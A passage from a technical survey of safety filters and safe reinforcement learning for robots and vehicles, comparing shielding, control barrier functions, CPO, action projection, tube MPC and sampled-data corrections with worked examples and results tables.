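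*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares shielding with two related methods. One, a backup control barrier function, changes each action as little as needed to keep the system in states from which the backup would succeed. The other, gatekeeper, tries many times for switching to the backup and keeps the policy in control if any of them gives a safe path. This helps when switching would fail now but succeed a few seconds later. Gatekeeper also tries the single switching time that shielding uses, so it intervenes only when shielding would too.

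In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket. In another simulation, a car on a motorway had a clear lane ahead, and its backup controller would change lanes. The reported results are averages over five trials.

| | Backup barrier function | Shielding | gatekeeper |
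|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time the policy was in control | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computation per step | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Motorway: time the policy was in control | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: computation per step | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its computation time in the hallway to 1.3 ms. But its advantage depends on predicting further ahead. In the hallway it simulated up to 22 seconds of motion, compared with about 12 for shielding. For up to 10 of those seconds it also had to predict what the policy would do, which is possible when the policy is a network but not when it is a human driver.

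### Where each filter does its work

| Filter | Computed beforehand | Work at each step | Effect of more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A small terminal set and its local controller | A planning problem, generally nonconvex for nonlinear systems | Each one adds N unknowns to the plan |
| Reachability | H for every state | Looking up H, sometimes with a small optimisation | The grid grows exponentially |
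| Switching | A backup controller and its terminal set | One or more simulations | Simulation slows down, and a good backup may be harder to design |

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit for computing large safe sets in advance at three or four state variables. Predictive and switching filters can handle larger systems, but they must finish computing before the next action is due. The choice of filter therefore depends mostly on whether the system is small enough for a grid and, if not, whether a trusted backup controller exists.

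### When no safe action exists

A gust of wind or an error in the model can push a system into a state from which the predictive filter finds no plan. If the previous plan no longer works either, the filter cannot supply a safe action.

The usual remedy is to let the plan exceed its limits by a slack and keep the total slack small. Wabersich and Zeilinger show that this does not guarantee recovery, and propose a modified version. With the state limits written as c(s) ≤ 0, they compute

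h_PB(s) = the smallest value of α·ξ_N + Σ‖ξⱼ‖, summed over j = 0, …, N − 1,

subject to c(sⱼ) ≤ ξⱼ − Δⱼ and h_T(s_N) ≤ ξ_N.

The slacks ξⱼ cannot be negative, and the limits on actions cannot be relaxed. The margins Δⱼ start at zero and grow along the plan. The function h_T is at most zero in the terminal set, and outside that set some action can always reduce h_T. The result, h_PB, is a predictive control barrier function. It is zero where a plan needs no slack and positive elsewhere. After computing the slacks, the filter searches for the action closest to the proposal that needs no more slack than the amount computed.

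The growing margins make the system recover. Suppose Δⱼ = 0.1j and the best plan exceeds a limit by 0.3 three steps ahead, so it needs a slack of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 there. One step later, the same state is two steps ahead, and the slack falls to 0.5. Without the margins, the slack would stay at 0.3, and the controller could keep postponing recovery.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with a large enough α, the system converges back to the region that needs no slack, provided that it starts within a certain larger region and no new disturbance arrives. In a simulation of a car that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line, every plotted run from the edge of that larger region recovered. This works for limits that a system can cross and come back from, such as the edge of a lane, but it can't undo a collision with a wall.

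When a violation is unavoidable, a filter can still limit the harm. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to correct the policy's actions. It minimises

‖u − u_prop‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, u) + δ),

where Q(s, u) is the predicted worst harm after action u, positive values mean a violation, and δ is a safety margin. If no action is safe, the exact minimiser's predicted harm is at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. The reason is that switching to the least harmful action could raise the first term by at most D². In simulation, a humanoid robot that received a strong push gave up its balance and fell away from the person next to it. Q is itself a trained network, though, so the filter offers an estimate of safety and not a guarantee.

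### Scoring actions to save time

Even a filter that looks only one step ahead can be slow. With a known barrier function B that is at most zero on the safe set, it has to find the nearest action with B(f(s, u)) ≤ 0. This is usually a nonconvex problem if the model is nonlinear or B is a neural network. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, replace B(f(s, u)) with one learned function of the state and the action:

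Q(s, u) = q₁(s) + q₂(s)u + uᵀQ₃(s)u.

Networks compute the coefficients from the state, and Q₃ is built so that Q is convex in u. However complicated the networks are, the filter solves only a small convex problem at each step.

This simple form can't match every barrier function closely, so the method must allow for errors. He and colleagues train Q to approximate a function that is at most −λ for at least one action in every safe state. If the learned values are off by at most e, the filter accepts actions whose learned value is at most −λ + e. At least one action always passes, and every action that passes has a true value of at most −λ + 2e. The system therefore stays safe if e is at most λ/2.

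The filters were tested on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, in runs from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. The table gives the share of runs that stayed within the limits.

| Filter | Policy imitating MPC | Reinforcement learning policy | Linear controller | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% | 0.02 ms |
| Learned barrier function | 63.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% | 2.3 ms |
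| Quadratic Q, no allowance for error | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% | 1 ms |
| Quadratic Q, with the allowance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 ms |

The learned filters did little until they included an allowance for their own errors. With this allowance, the filter also lowered the control cost for all three policies by 1% to 24%, probably because the runs that broke limits also had high control costs. MPC needed about 38 ms per step to reach 100%. However, the pendulum has only two state variables, and bounding the learning error gets much harder with more of them.

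### Filters on larger robots

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive hardware test. A robot hand with 16 joints had to move four objects, including a knife and a wineglass, into 4,800 positions over 13.3 hours. A learned filter corrected the policy's actions to avoid dropping the object. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the goals were divided equally among the four combinations of policy and filter, that means 12 fewer drops and about 44 more missed goals. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. Engineers can adjust the strength of the correction, but the filter has no formal guarantee.

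Filters have also partly succeeded with vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

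A safety filter can still fail even with a perfect model. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looked ahead with an exact simulator. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one combination it reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%. Of the 500 runs in that combination, the filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. Besides detecting an unsafe action, a filter has to find a good alternative to it.

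### Jerky and stalled behaviour

A filter that intervenes only when necessary will often intervene late and forcefully. With model predictive shielding, the car whose policy always proposes coasting brakes fully for 0.8 seconds from 10.6 metres, coasts for one step and then brakes fully until it stops. In the hallway, two of the filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it stayed safe but never reached its goal. The policy in these examples ignores the filter and keeps proposing the same actions, as it did with the barrier quadratic program.

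One answer is to train the policy with the filter active, so that it learns to avoid being overridden. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. On a simulated walking task, Zhang and colleagues' 29-joint humanoid stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. The drawback is that an engineer can no longer use an off-the-shelf policy, which was part of the filter's original appeal.

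Another answer is to intervene earlier and more gently. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the proposal with the action of a safe controller:

u = (1 − λ)u_prop + λu_safe.

The weight λ on the safe action now depends on the risk. Suppose the proposal's safety margin is −1 after an allowance for randomness, and the safe action's margin is 3. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, λ = ¼ brings it to zero. Cao and colleagues used the method to train a policy on a physical cart that balances a pole. But the linear assumption can fail badly around obstacles. If the policy steers left around a tree and the safe controller steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Cao and colleagues' design can still make a hard switch to the safe controller when a check on the action itself fails.

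*Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) addresses stalling by extending MPC's convergence results to predictive filters. The resulting filter can guarantee that the system approaches a target or follows a reference path. The paper demonstrates this on a driver-assistance problem. The filter must therefore be given the target or path, whereas an ordinary filter needs only the limits.

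## What does safe reinforcement learning guarantee?

Safety filters and MPC usually need a model of the system. Reinforcement learning can work without one because it improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward that scores each step. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits to this process, and its methods offer two different kinds of guarantee. Some limit the average harm a policy does, while others rule out every unsafe action.

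### A limit on the average

The usual way to write an average limit is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost. If the cost counts crashes, it is 1 at a step with a crash and 0 otherwise. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget.

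Suppose the limit is an average of 0.01 crashes per episode. A policy that crashes in 10 of 1,000 episodes meets it exactly. The limit doesn't restrict which episodes those are, so if 1% of episodes start on the same street, the policy can crash there every time. If crashing sometimes saves time, the best policy will crash as often as the limit allows.

Many methods also discount future costs, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.0066. A policy that drives well for 500 steps and then crashes in every episode would therefore meet a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost.

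Setting the budget to zero rules out crashes, because an average of non-negative costs is zero only if the probability of a crash is zero. But a learning algorithm estimates that average from a finite number of episodes, and crashes may still be possible even if none occur in those episodes.

### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price. They train the policy to maximise J_R(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), where the multiplier ν is the price of one unit of cost, and adjust the price as training goes on:

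ν ← max(0, ν + β(J_C(π) − d)).

The penalty for each hazard entry rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the limit is 25 hazard entries per episode, the policy makes 65, and each entry saves the robot time worth 2 units of reward. With β = 0.01 and a starting penalty of zero, the penalty rises by 0.4 per update. It takes five updates to reach 2, and until then entering hazards still increases the policy's net reward, so the policy stays over the limit. The penalty also keeps rising until the number of entries falls to 25, so it can overshoot and make the robot overcautious.

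Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed both problems on simulated robots in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. On one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its safety limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then exceeded the limit sharply. Starting the penalty weight at 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the reward. A fixed weight was no easier to choose. On the same four-legged task, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

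The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, because the policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the budget, and not just the last one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy from data that the current policy π_k collected. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s before returning to the current policy. Each update solves

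maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

A is the same kind of advantage for reward, and D is the average KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions. The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would choose. The prediction is inexact because the new policy would visit different states. The limit δ keeps this error small by keeping the two policies similar.

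Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

This bound can be too loose to rule anything out. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step in an unsafe state adds 1 to the cost, even a policy that spends all its time in unsafe states has a discounted cost of only 100. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that always keeps a policy within the budget if it starts there, but they didn't use it because its steps would be too small for practical training.

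Even the loose bound assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, which it can't do for a neural network. CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Here Δθ is the change in the network's parameters, g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and H is a matrix of second derivatives. CPO estimates g, b, H and the current cost from sampled trajectories. Rare events make the cost estimate particularly unreliable. If a policy crashes in 2% of episodes, twice the budget of 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no crashes about 13% of the time. CPO then checks the proposed step, but it uses the same samples.

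If such a failure leaves the policy so far over budget that no permitted step would bring it back within budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, this margin nearly made up for the approximation errors, and CPO kept the cost close to the limit.

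Later tests were less favourable to CPO. In *SteinGate* (2026), its cost stayed close to or above the limit, and it often violated the limit during training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared CPO with a Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) on seven simulated tasks. The table shows the share of safe episodes and the average reward on four of those tasks.

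| Task | CPO: safe | CPO: reward | Lagrangian PPO: safe | Lagrangian PPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot, reach goals | 86% | −1.5 | 47% | 2.8 |
| Car, reach goals | 82% | −0.89 | 45% | 2.6 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | 8.7 |
| Hopping robot, speed limit | 100% | 880 | 58% | 890 |

CPO was safer on all four tasks, but its reward on the goal tasks was negative, which means that much of its safety came from not doing the task. It combined safety with a good reward only on the hopping robot. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) found a similar trade-off for PPO with a learned projection, which had fewer violations than the Lagrangian methods but less reward, sometimes much less.

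More recent methods violate constraints less often. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in 0.48% of episodes on a car task, compared with 6.56% for a competing method, with a return only 7% lower. That rate may be low enough for a limit on wear or energy use, but about one unsafe episode in 200 is far too many when the constraint is avoiding collisions.

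### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Provably safe reinforcement learning restricts individual actions instead of averages. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) requires every action to lead to a recoverable state, the same condition that a safety filter uses. The guarantee holds from the first training step, under the same assumptions about the model and the starting state.

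A safeguard can enforce the condition in three ways:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for one from a trusted source, such as a backup controller.
- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.
- Masking limits the policy's choice to safe actions from the start.

If there are only a few possible actions, masking removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, a ray mask shrinks the whole range of possible actions towards the centre of the safe range. For the car at 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the barrier condition required an acceleration between −5 and −4 m/s². If the car can also accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and the untrained policy proposes coasting (0 m/s²), replacing that action with full braking gives −5 m/s² and projecting it gives −4. Coasting is 4.5 above the centre of the safe range, −4.5, which is 60% of the way from there to the top of the full range.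 The ray mask therefore returns the point 60% of the way from the centre to the top of the safe range, −4.2. The mask also changes actions that were already safe. For example, a proposal of −4.2 becomes −4.48.

A hard safeguard usually lowers reward somewhat. In a navigation test from *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), plain PPO broke a constraint in 4.6% of episodes. PPO with a safeguard that used MPC to judge whether an action was safe had no violations, but its reward was 12% lower.

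### What the policy learns behind a safeguard

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train with a projection. The training algorithm can treat the projection as part of the environment, so the policy proposes an action and receives the outcome, with no indication that the projection changed the action. Alternatively, it can treat the projection as part of the policy and compute gradients through it, as with a constraint layer. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, using HardNet-Cvx and barrier constraints.

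Learning loses information whether the projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the car brakes at 4 m/s² whether the policy proposes coasting or full acceleration. The reward is the same for both proposals, so the algorithm can't learn which is better. It learns more only when random exploration proposes harder braking. If the projection is part of the policy, gradient saturation removes the whole gradient for any proposal above −4 m/s², because acceleration is the car's only action. The ray mask keeps some of the gradient, but the safe range in this example is so narrow that the gradient shrinks to a fifteenth for proposals above the centre of that range.

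The most useful remedy Walter and colleagues tried was adding a term c‖a_safe − a‖² to the training loss, where a is the proposed action and a_safe is the corrected one. Its gradient pulls unsafe proposals back towards the safe set even when the projection blocks the rest of the gradient. They also tried ignoring the ray mask's effect on the gradient, which moves the policy in the right direction only if the best action is safe.

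They tested the safeguards with PPO, SAC (soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm) and SHAC, which differentiates the reward through the simulator. PPO and SAC treated the safeguard as part of the environment, while SHAC computed gradients through it. The table gives the average return, excluding runs that failed to converge. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
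|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Home battery and heat pump | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Home battery and heat pump | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Home battery and heat pump | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

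No safeguard was best on every task. PPO improved greatly on the two balancing tasks, probably because the safe states there also earn reward, so the safeguard guided its exploration. SHAC got worse on the quadrotor, as the blocked gradient would suggest, and the extra loss term restored projection to the level of training without a safeguard. The swings on the energy task are harder to explain. Walter and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings only for training without a safeguard.

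The safeguards also slowed training. In the pendulum test, projection multiplied computing time by 4.5 to 5.1 and the ray mask by 7.5 to 9.9, partly because each used a general-purpose convex solver.

### Training with a filter and removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted a policy that would stay safe after training without a safeguard in place, because a walking robot has little computing power to spare and its sensors are noisy. During training, their barrier filter corrects each action with the one-step projection formula. The policy also receives a penalty when its proposed action breaks the barrier condition or differs from the corrected action.

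They tested the effect of each part on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, in 1,000 random environments.

| Used in training | Success with a filter at run time | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy with no safety training, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. The penalty accounts for almost all of the success without a run-time filter. The combined method succeeded in 92.7% of 1,000 environments and the penalty alone in 91.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, the combined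 method's lead over the penalty alone grew to about four percentage points.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation and ran the policy on the real machine without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed 30-centimetre steps that a policy trained without the method failed to climb. These results are impressive evidence but not a guarantee, because their theorem covers a simplified robot with the filter switched on, and even then allows a small violation that shrinks as the simulation's time step gets shorter. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

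### Keeping the parameters safe

A training algorithm can also restrict how the network's parameters change, without modifying its actions. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) start from a backup controller known to be safe and add a network whose output is initially zero. The combined policy is therefore safe before training begins, and each update must keep it safe.

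Let g(θ) measure the worst violation of the policy with parameters θ over a set of simulated runs, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means every run was safe. If g is smooth, with a constant ℓ that limits its curvature, then after a change Δθ

g(θ + Δθ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)ᵀΔθ + (ℓ/2)‖Δθ‖².

The method finds the update closest to the ordinary gradient step that keeps the right-hand side at or below zero. With one parameter, g(θ) = −0.3, a slope of 1 and ℓ = 2, the condition is −0.3 + Δθ + Δθ² ≤ 0. A gradient step of 0.5 would violate this condition, so the method shortens it to about 0.24. If the current policy is safe, making no change satisfies the condition, so a safe update always exists and, by induction, every policy in the sequence is safe.

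The gradient of g is usually unavailable, so the method estimates it from recent parameter changes and their measured violations. It searches for the new update only among combinations of those changes, which keeps the problem small even for a large network. The method also estimates ℓ, and if the new policy proves unsafe in simulation, it increases ℓ and tries again.

The guarantee therefore covers only the simulated runs. Cao, Borrelli and Joa propose checking selected dangerous scenarios instead of every state, but leave the choice of scenarios to future work. The method also has to run the unmodified update to measure its constraint violation. That update may be unsafe, so these checks should run in a simulator rather than on a real machine.

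In their control experiment, the policy imitated a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour became more like the expert's, but it could still bring the system to rest from the states where the backup controller could. The expert failed from many of those states. The system had only two state variables and there was no reward to learn from, so the experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on larger robots.

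Chen and colleagues use almost the same inequality to keep the nominal controller behind their barrier filter stable during training. For a linear system, they can calculate the constraint and its gradient exactly, so the proof doesn't depend on which test scenarios are chosen. If training starts from an unstable controller, each update reduces the constraint violation, as long as the update problem stays solvable. The 512 trajectories sampled per update affect how well the controller performs, but not whether it stays stable. The barrier filter keeps the robot away from obstacles throughout training.

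The table shows when each kind of method provides safety.

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | No guarantee | Average cost within budget if training converges |
| CPO | Average cost near the budget, with a loose bound | The same |
| Replacement, projection or masking | Every action is safe if the model is right | The same, while the safeguard stays on |
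| CBF-RL | Safe up to a small time-step error, for the simplified model | Measured only, unless the filter stays on |
| Weight-space projection | Every accepted policy is safe on the simulated runs | The same, without a filter |
| Policy optimisation through a barrier filter | Safe, for linear systems | The same, while the filter stays on |

### Reinforcement learning against MPC

Safe-control-gym, a benchmark suite from 2021, made it easier to compare reinforcement learning with MPC on the same simulated systems. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff gave MPC an imperfect model, trained PPO and SAC on the true system five times each, and tuned the settings of all three. The table shows the average cost of MPC and of the better learning algorithm. The last column is the share of MPC's cost that a controller could save if it knew all the disturbances in advance.

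| System | What the model misses | MPC | Best learned policy | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Random noise in one variable | 101.4 | 103.5 | 11% |
| Pole on a cart | Random noise in all variables | 88.0 | 93.3 | 88% |
| Pole on a cart | Friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | 96.3 | 98% |
| Chemical reactor | The true reaction rates | 1,332 | 1,346 | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | Air effects near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 | 4% |

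MPC beat every run of the better reinforcement learning algorithm in four cases, but lost to all five of its runs in the case with friction and an uneven track. The reactor's model was also wrong, but the process is slow enough for MPC to correct its errors as it runs. Random noise in all variables did hurt MPC, but learning couldn't help because the noise is unpredictable. Reinforcement learning won where the model's error hurt performance and could be predicted from the state. In that case SAC succeeded and PPO diverged, but on the quadrotor it was SAC that diverged. An engineer could also learn the missing force from data and add it to the MPC model, but this wasn't tested.

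Schulte and colleagues compare costs but not violations. *Hamiltonian Primal-Dual Policy Reinforcement Learning for Derivative-Free Model-Based Control* (2026) reports feasibility on a small problem with a known solution. A model-based method found the best control almost exactly and respected the limits. Of the two methods trained with a penalty, PPO respected the limits in two of five runs and SAC in all five, but their controls were much further from the optimum. The comparison favors the model-based method because it searched a grid of 401 control values that happened to include the exact optimal ones.

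He and colleagues compared learned controllers, filters and MPC in their 2025 work on barrier functions that need no model. Adding a filter to an unsafe learned policy made it about as safe as one trained for safety. But including the barrier constraint when optimising the policy worked better than adding a filter afterwards, as with constraint layers. The resulting policy kept the system safe in every test and had a lower cost. MPC finished its calculations within each time step, so speed alone was no reason to replace it.

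None of these tests compares constraint violations across MPC, reinforcement learning and a constraint layer such as HardNet. The available results favour MPC when a reasonable model exists and the solver is fast enough.

### When reinforcement learning is the better choice

Reinforcement learning has the clearest advantage when no usable model exists, because MPC needs one to plan. But the hard guarantees above also need a model. In practice, the model for safety can be much simpler than the one for performance. Yang and colleagues' obstacle filter treated the humanoid as a point moving across the floor, while the policy learned to coordinate 12 leg joints. Without even a simple model like this, an engineer can only limit averages or measure failure rates.

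Reinforcement learning is also a good choice when a simulator exists but its gradients are missing or unreliable, for example because a foot hits the ground or the reward jumps when a task succeeds. Differentiable predictive control and policies trained through a constraint layer rely on those gradients, while PPO only needs to run the simulator and record the reward. On the noisy home energy task without a safeguard, SHAC used the simulator's gradients, and PPO's return was about 40 times closer to zero than SHAC's.

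## Where do the guarantees stop?

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem, so it holds only while its assumptions do. Most of the methods assume that the model is right, the controller acts on time, the sensors measure the true state, a feasible action exists, the computer calculates exactly, and someone has written down every constraint that matters. No real machine fully meets all of these assumptions. Engineers can compensate for most of the deviations, usually with a larger margin, but each fix depends on further assumptions.

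### A wrong model

According to the safety margin d − v²/10, the braking car is safe at 10 m/s when it is 12 metres from the wall. On the wet road, the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

A robust barrier function allows for the worst error within a known bound. Suppose the true rate of change of the state differs from the model's by an unknown vector of length at most w̄. Then h can fall faster than the model predicts by at most ‖∇h‖w̄, and the filter adds that amount to the barrier condition:

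∇hᵀ(f + gu) ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖w̄.

For the car, the simplest robust version replaces the margin with d − v²/8. This works on wet and dry roads, but on a dry road the car stays 12.5 metres away when 10 would be enough. To cover ice, where braking might slow the car at only 1 m/s², it would have to stay 50 metres away. In a test from *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), the enlarged margins blocked a gate completely.

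Tube MPC applies the same idea to plans. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) describes a version for a two-wheeled balancing robot. The controller plans with the undisturbed model, and a feedback rule steers the real state back towards the plan. If feedback shrinks the deviation to 0.815 of its size at each step and a disturbance adds at most δ₁, the largest possible deviation follows

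δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815δᵢ + δ₁,

which approaches 5.4δ₁. This is the radius of a tube around the plan, and the whole tube has to fit inside the limits. If one step's disturbance can push a robot 0.1 metres off course in a corridor with 1 metre of free space on each side, the plan must stay within 0.46 metres of the centre line. The plan also has to leave some of the motors' force unused, for the feedback.

The performance lost to tightening depends on how carefully the designer sizes the tube. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that fixed bounds often make driving too cautious, because the worst disturbance is usually absent. It instead estimates the bounds from the road's curvature, and smooths the estimates because sudden changes in the limits could destabilise the vehicle. For racing, *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous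 Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) leaves the limits unchanged at the first planned step and tightens them progressively after that. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) simulated drones carrying a shared structure and found that tightening substantially reduced failures in a demanding manoeuvre. Tracking accuracy fell only slightly, but solve times increased.

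A controller can also learn the model as it runs. In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) start with a set of possible models and discard those that are inconsistent with the data, so the tube shrinks over time. They prove that the limits hold throughout. If a car's brakes might deliver anything from 3 to 5 m/s², the controller must allow 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Once data narrow the range to 4.5–5 m/s², it must allow only 11.1 metres. But the proof covers only systems whose parameters stay constant, so it doesn't cover a road that turns wet after the controller has narrowed the range on a dry surface.

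*Neural Barriers* (2026) compares its learned barrier with a robust barrier controller and an adaptive controller in three types of test. The robust controller stayed safe but kept the largest average distance from obstacles in two of the three types. The adaptive controller came closer in some of those tests when the researchers tuned it for each case. In the third type, where the disturbance changed over time, it broke the safety limit however they tuned it. The learned barrier had no observed violations there, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it is safe.

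### Acting in steps

The barrier theorem assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. A real controller holds each action for a fraction of a second before picking the next. Suppose a robot sets its own velocity, ẋ = u, and there is a wall at x = 1 metre. With h = 1 − x and α = 4, the barrier condition is u ≤ 4(1 − x). At x = 0.8, this allows speeds up to 0.8 m/s. If the controller holds that top speed for half a second, the robot ends up 20 centimetres past the wall, at x = 1.2.

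*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares corrections for this. The older approach adds a margin large enough to keep the continuous condition true throughout the step. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, it can move 0.5 metres in one step, which changes the right-hand side of the condition by up to 4 × 0.5 = 2. The corrected condition, u ≤ 4(1 − x) − 2, forces the robot to back away whenever it is within half a metre of the wall.

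Their best correction drops the demand that the continuous condition hold at every instant and requires only that h stay non-negative. With a time step T, it is

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

where η limits how quickly ḣ can fall during the step. After a time τ, h is then at least

(1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ),

where h₀ is its value at the start of the step. Neither term can be negative before the step ends, so the system stays safe between updates as well as at them. For the robot, ḣ is constant while the action is constant, so η is zero and the condition amounts to α ≤ 1/T = 2. At x = 0.8 the robot may move at 0.4 m/s, and it arrives exactly at the wall.

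The table shows, in units of h, how much of the safe set each correction can make unreachable on two simulated systems.

| Correction | Wheeled robot, 0.1 s | Wheeled robot, 0.01 s | Spacecraft, 0.1 s | Spacecraft, 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| Bound from top speed | 0.54 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Worst case over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
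| Bound on how fast ḣ falls | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

Making the step ten times shorter reduces the loss about tenfold for the middle two methods and a hundredfold for the last. When Breeden and colleagues tried to send the wheeled robot through a corridor 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the last method.

*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) instead designs the controller with an approximate model of the whole time step. It achieves "practical safety", which means the system may leave the safe set by a small amount that shrinks with the time step.

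A different failure can occur even with very short steps. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines states where the action's coefficient in the barrier condition is close to zero, so the condition permits almost any action. A continuous filter would adjust the action as soon as the state moved, but a real one holds the same action for a whole step.

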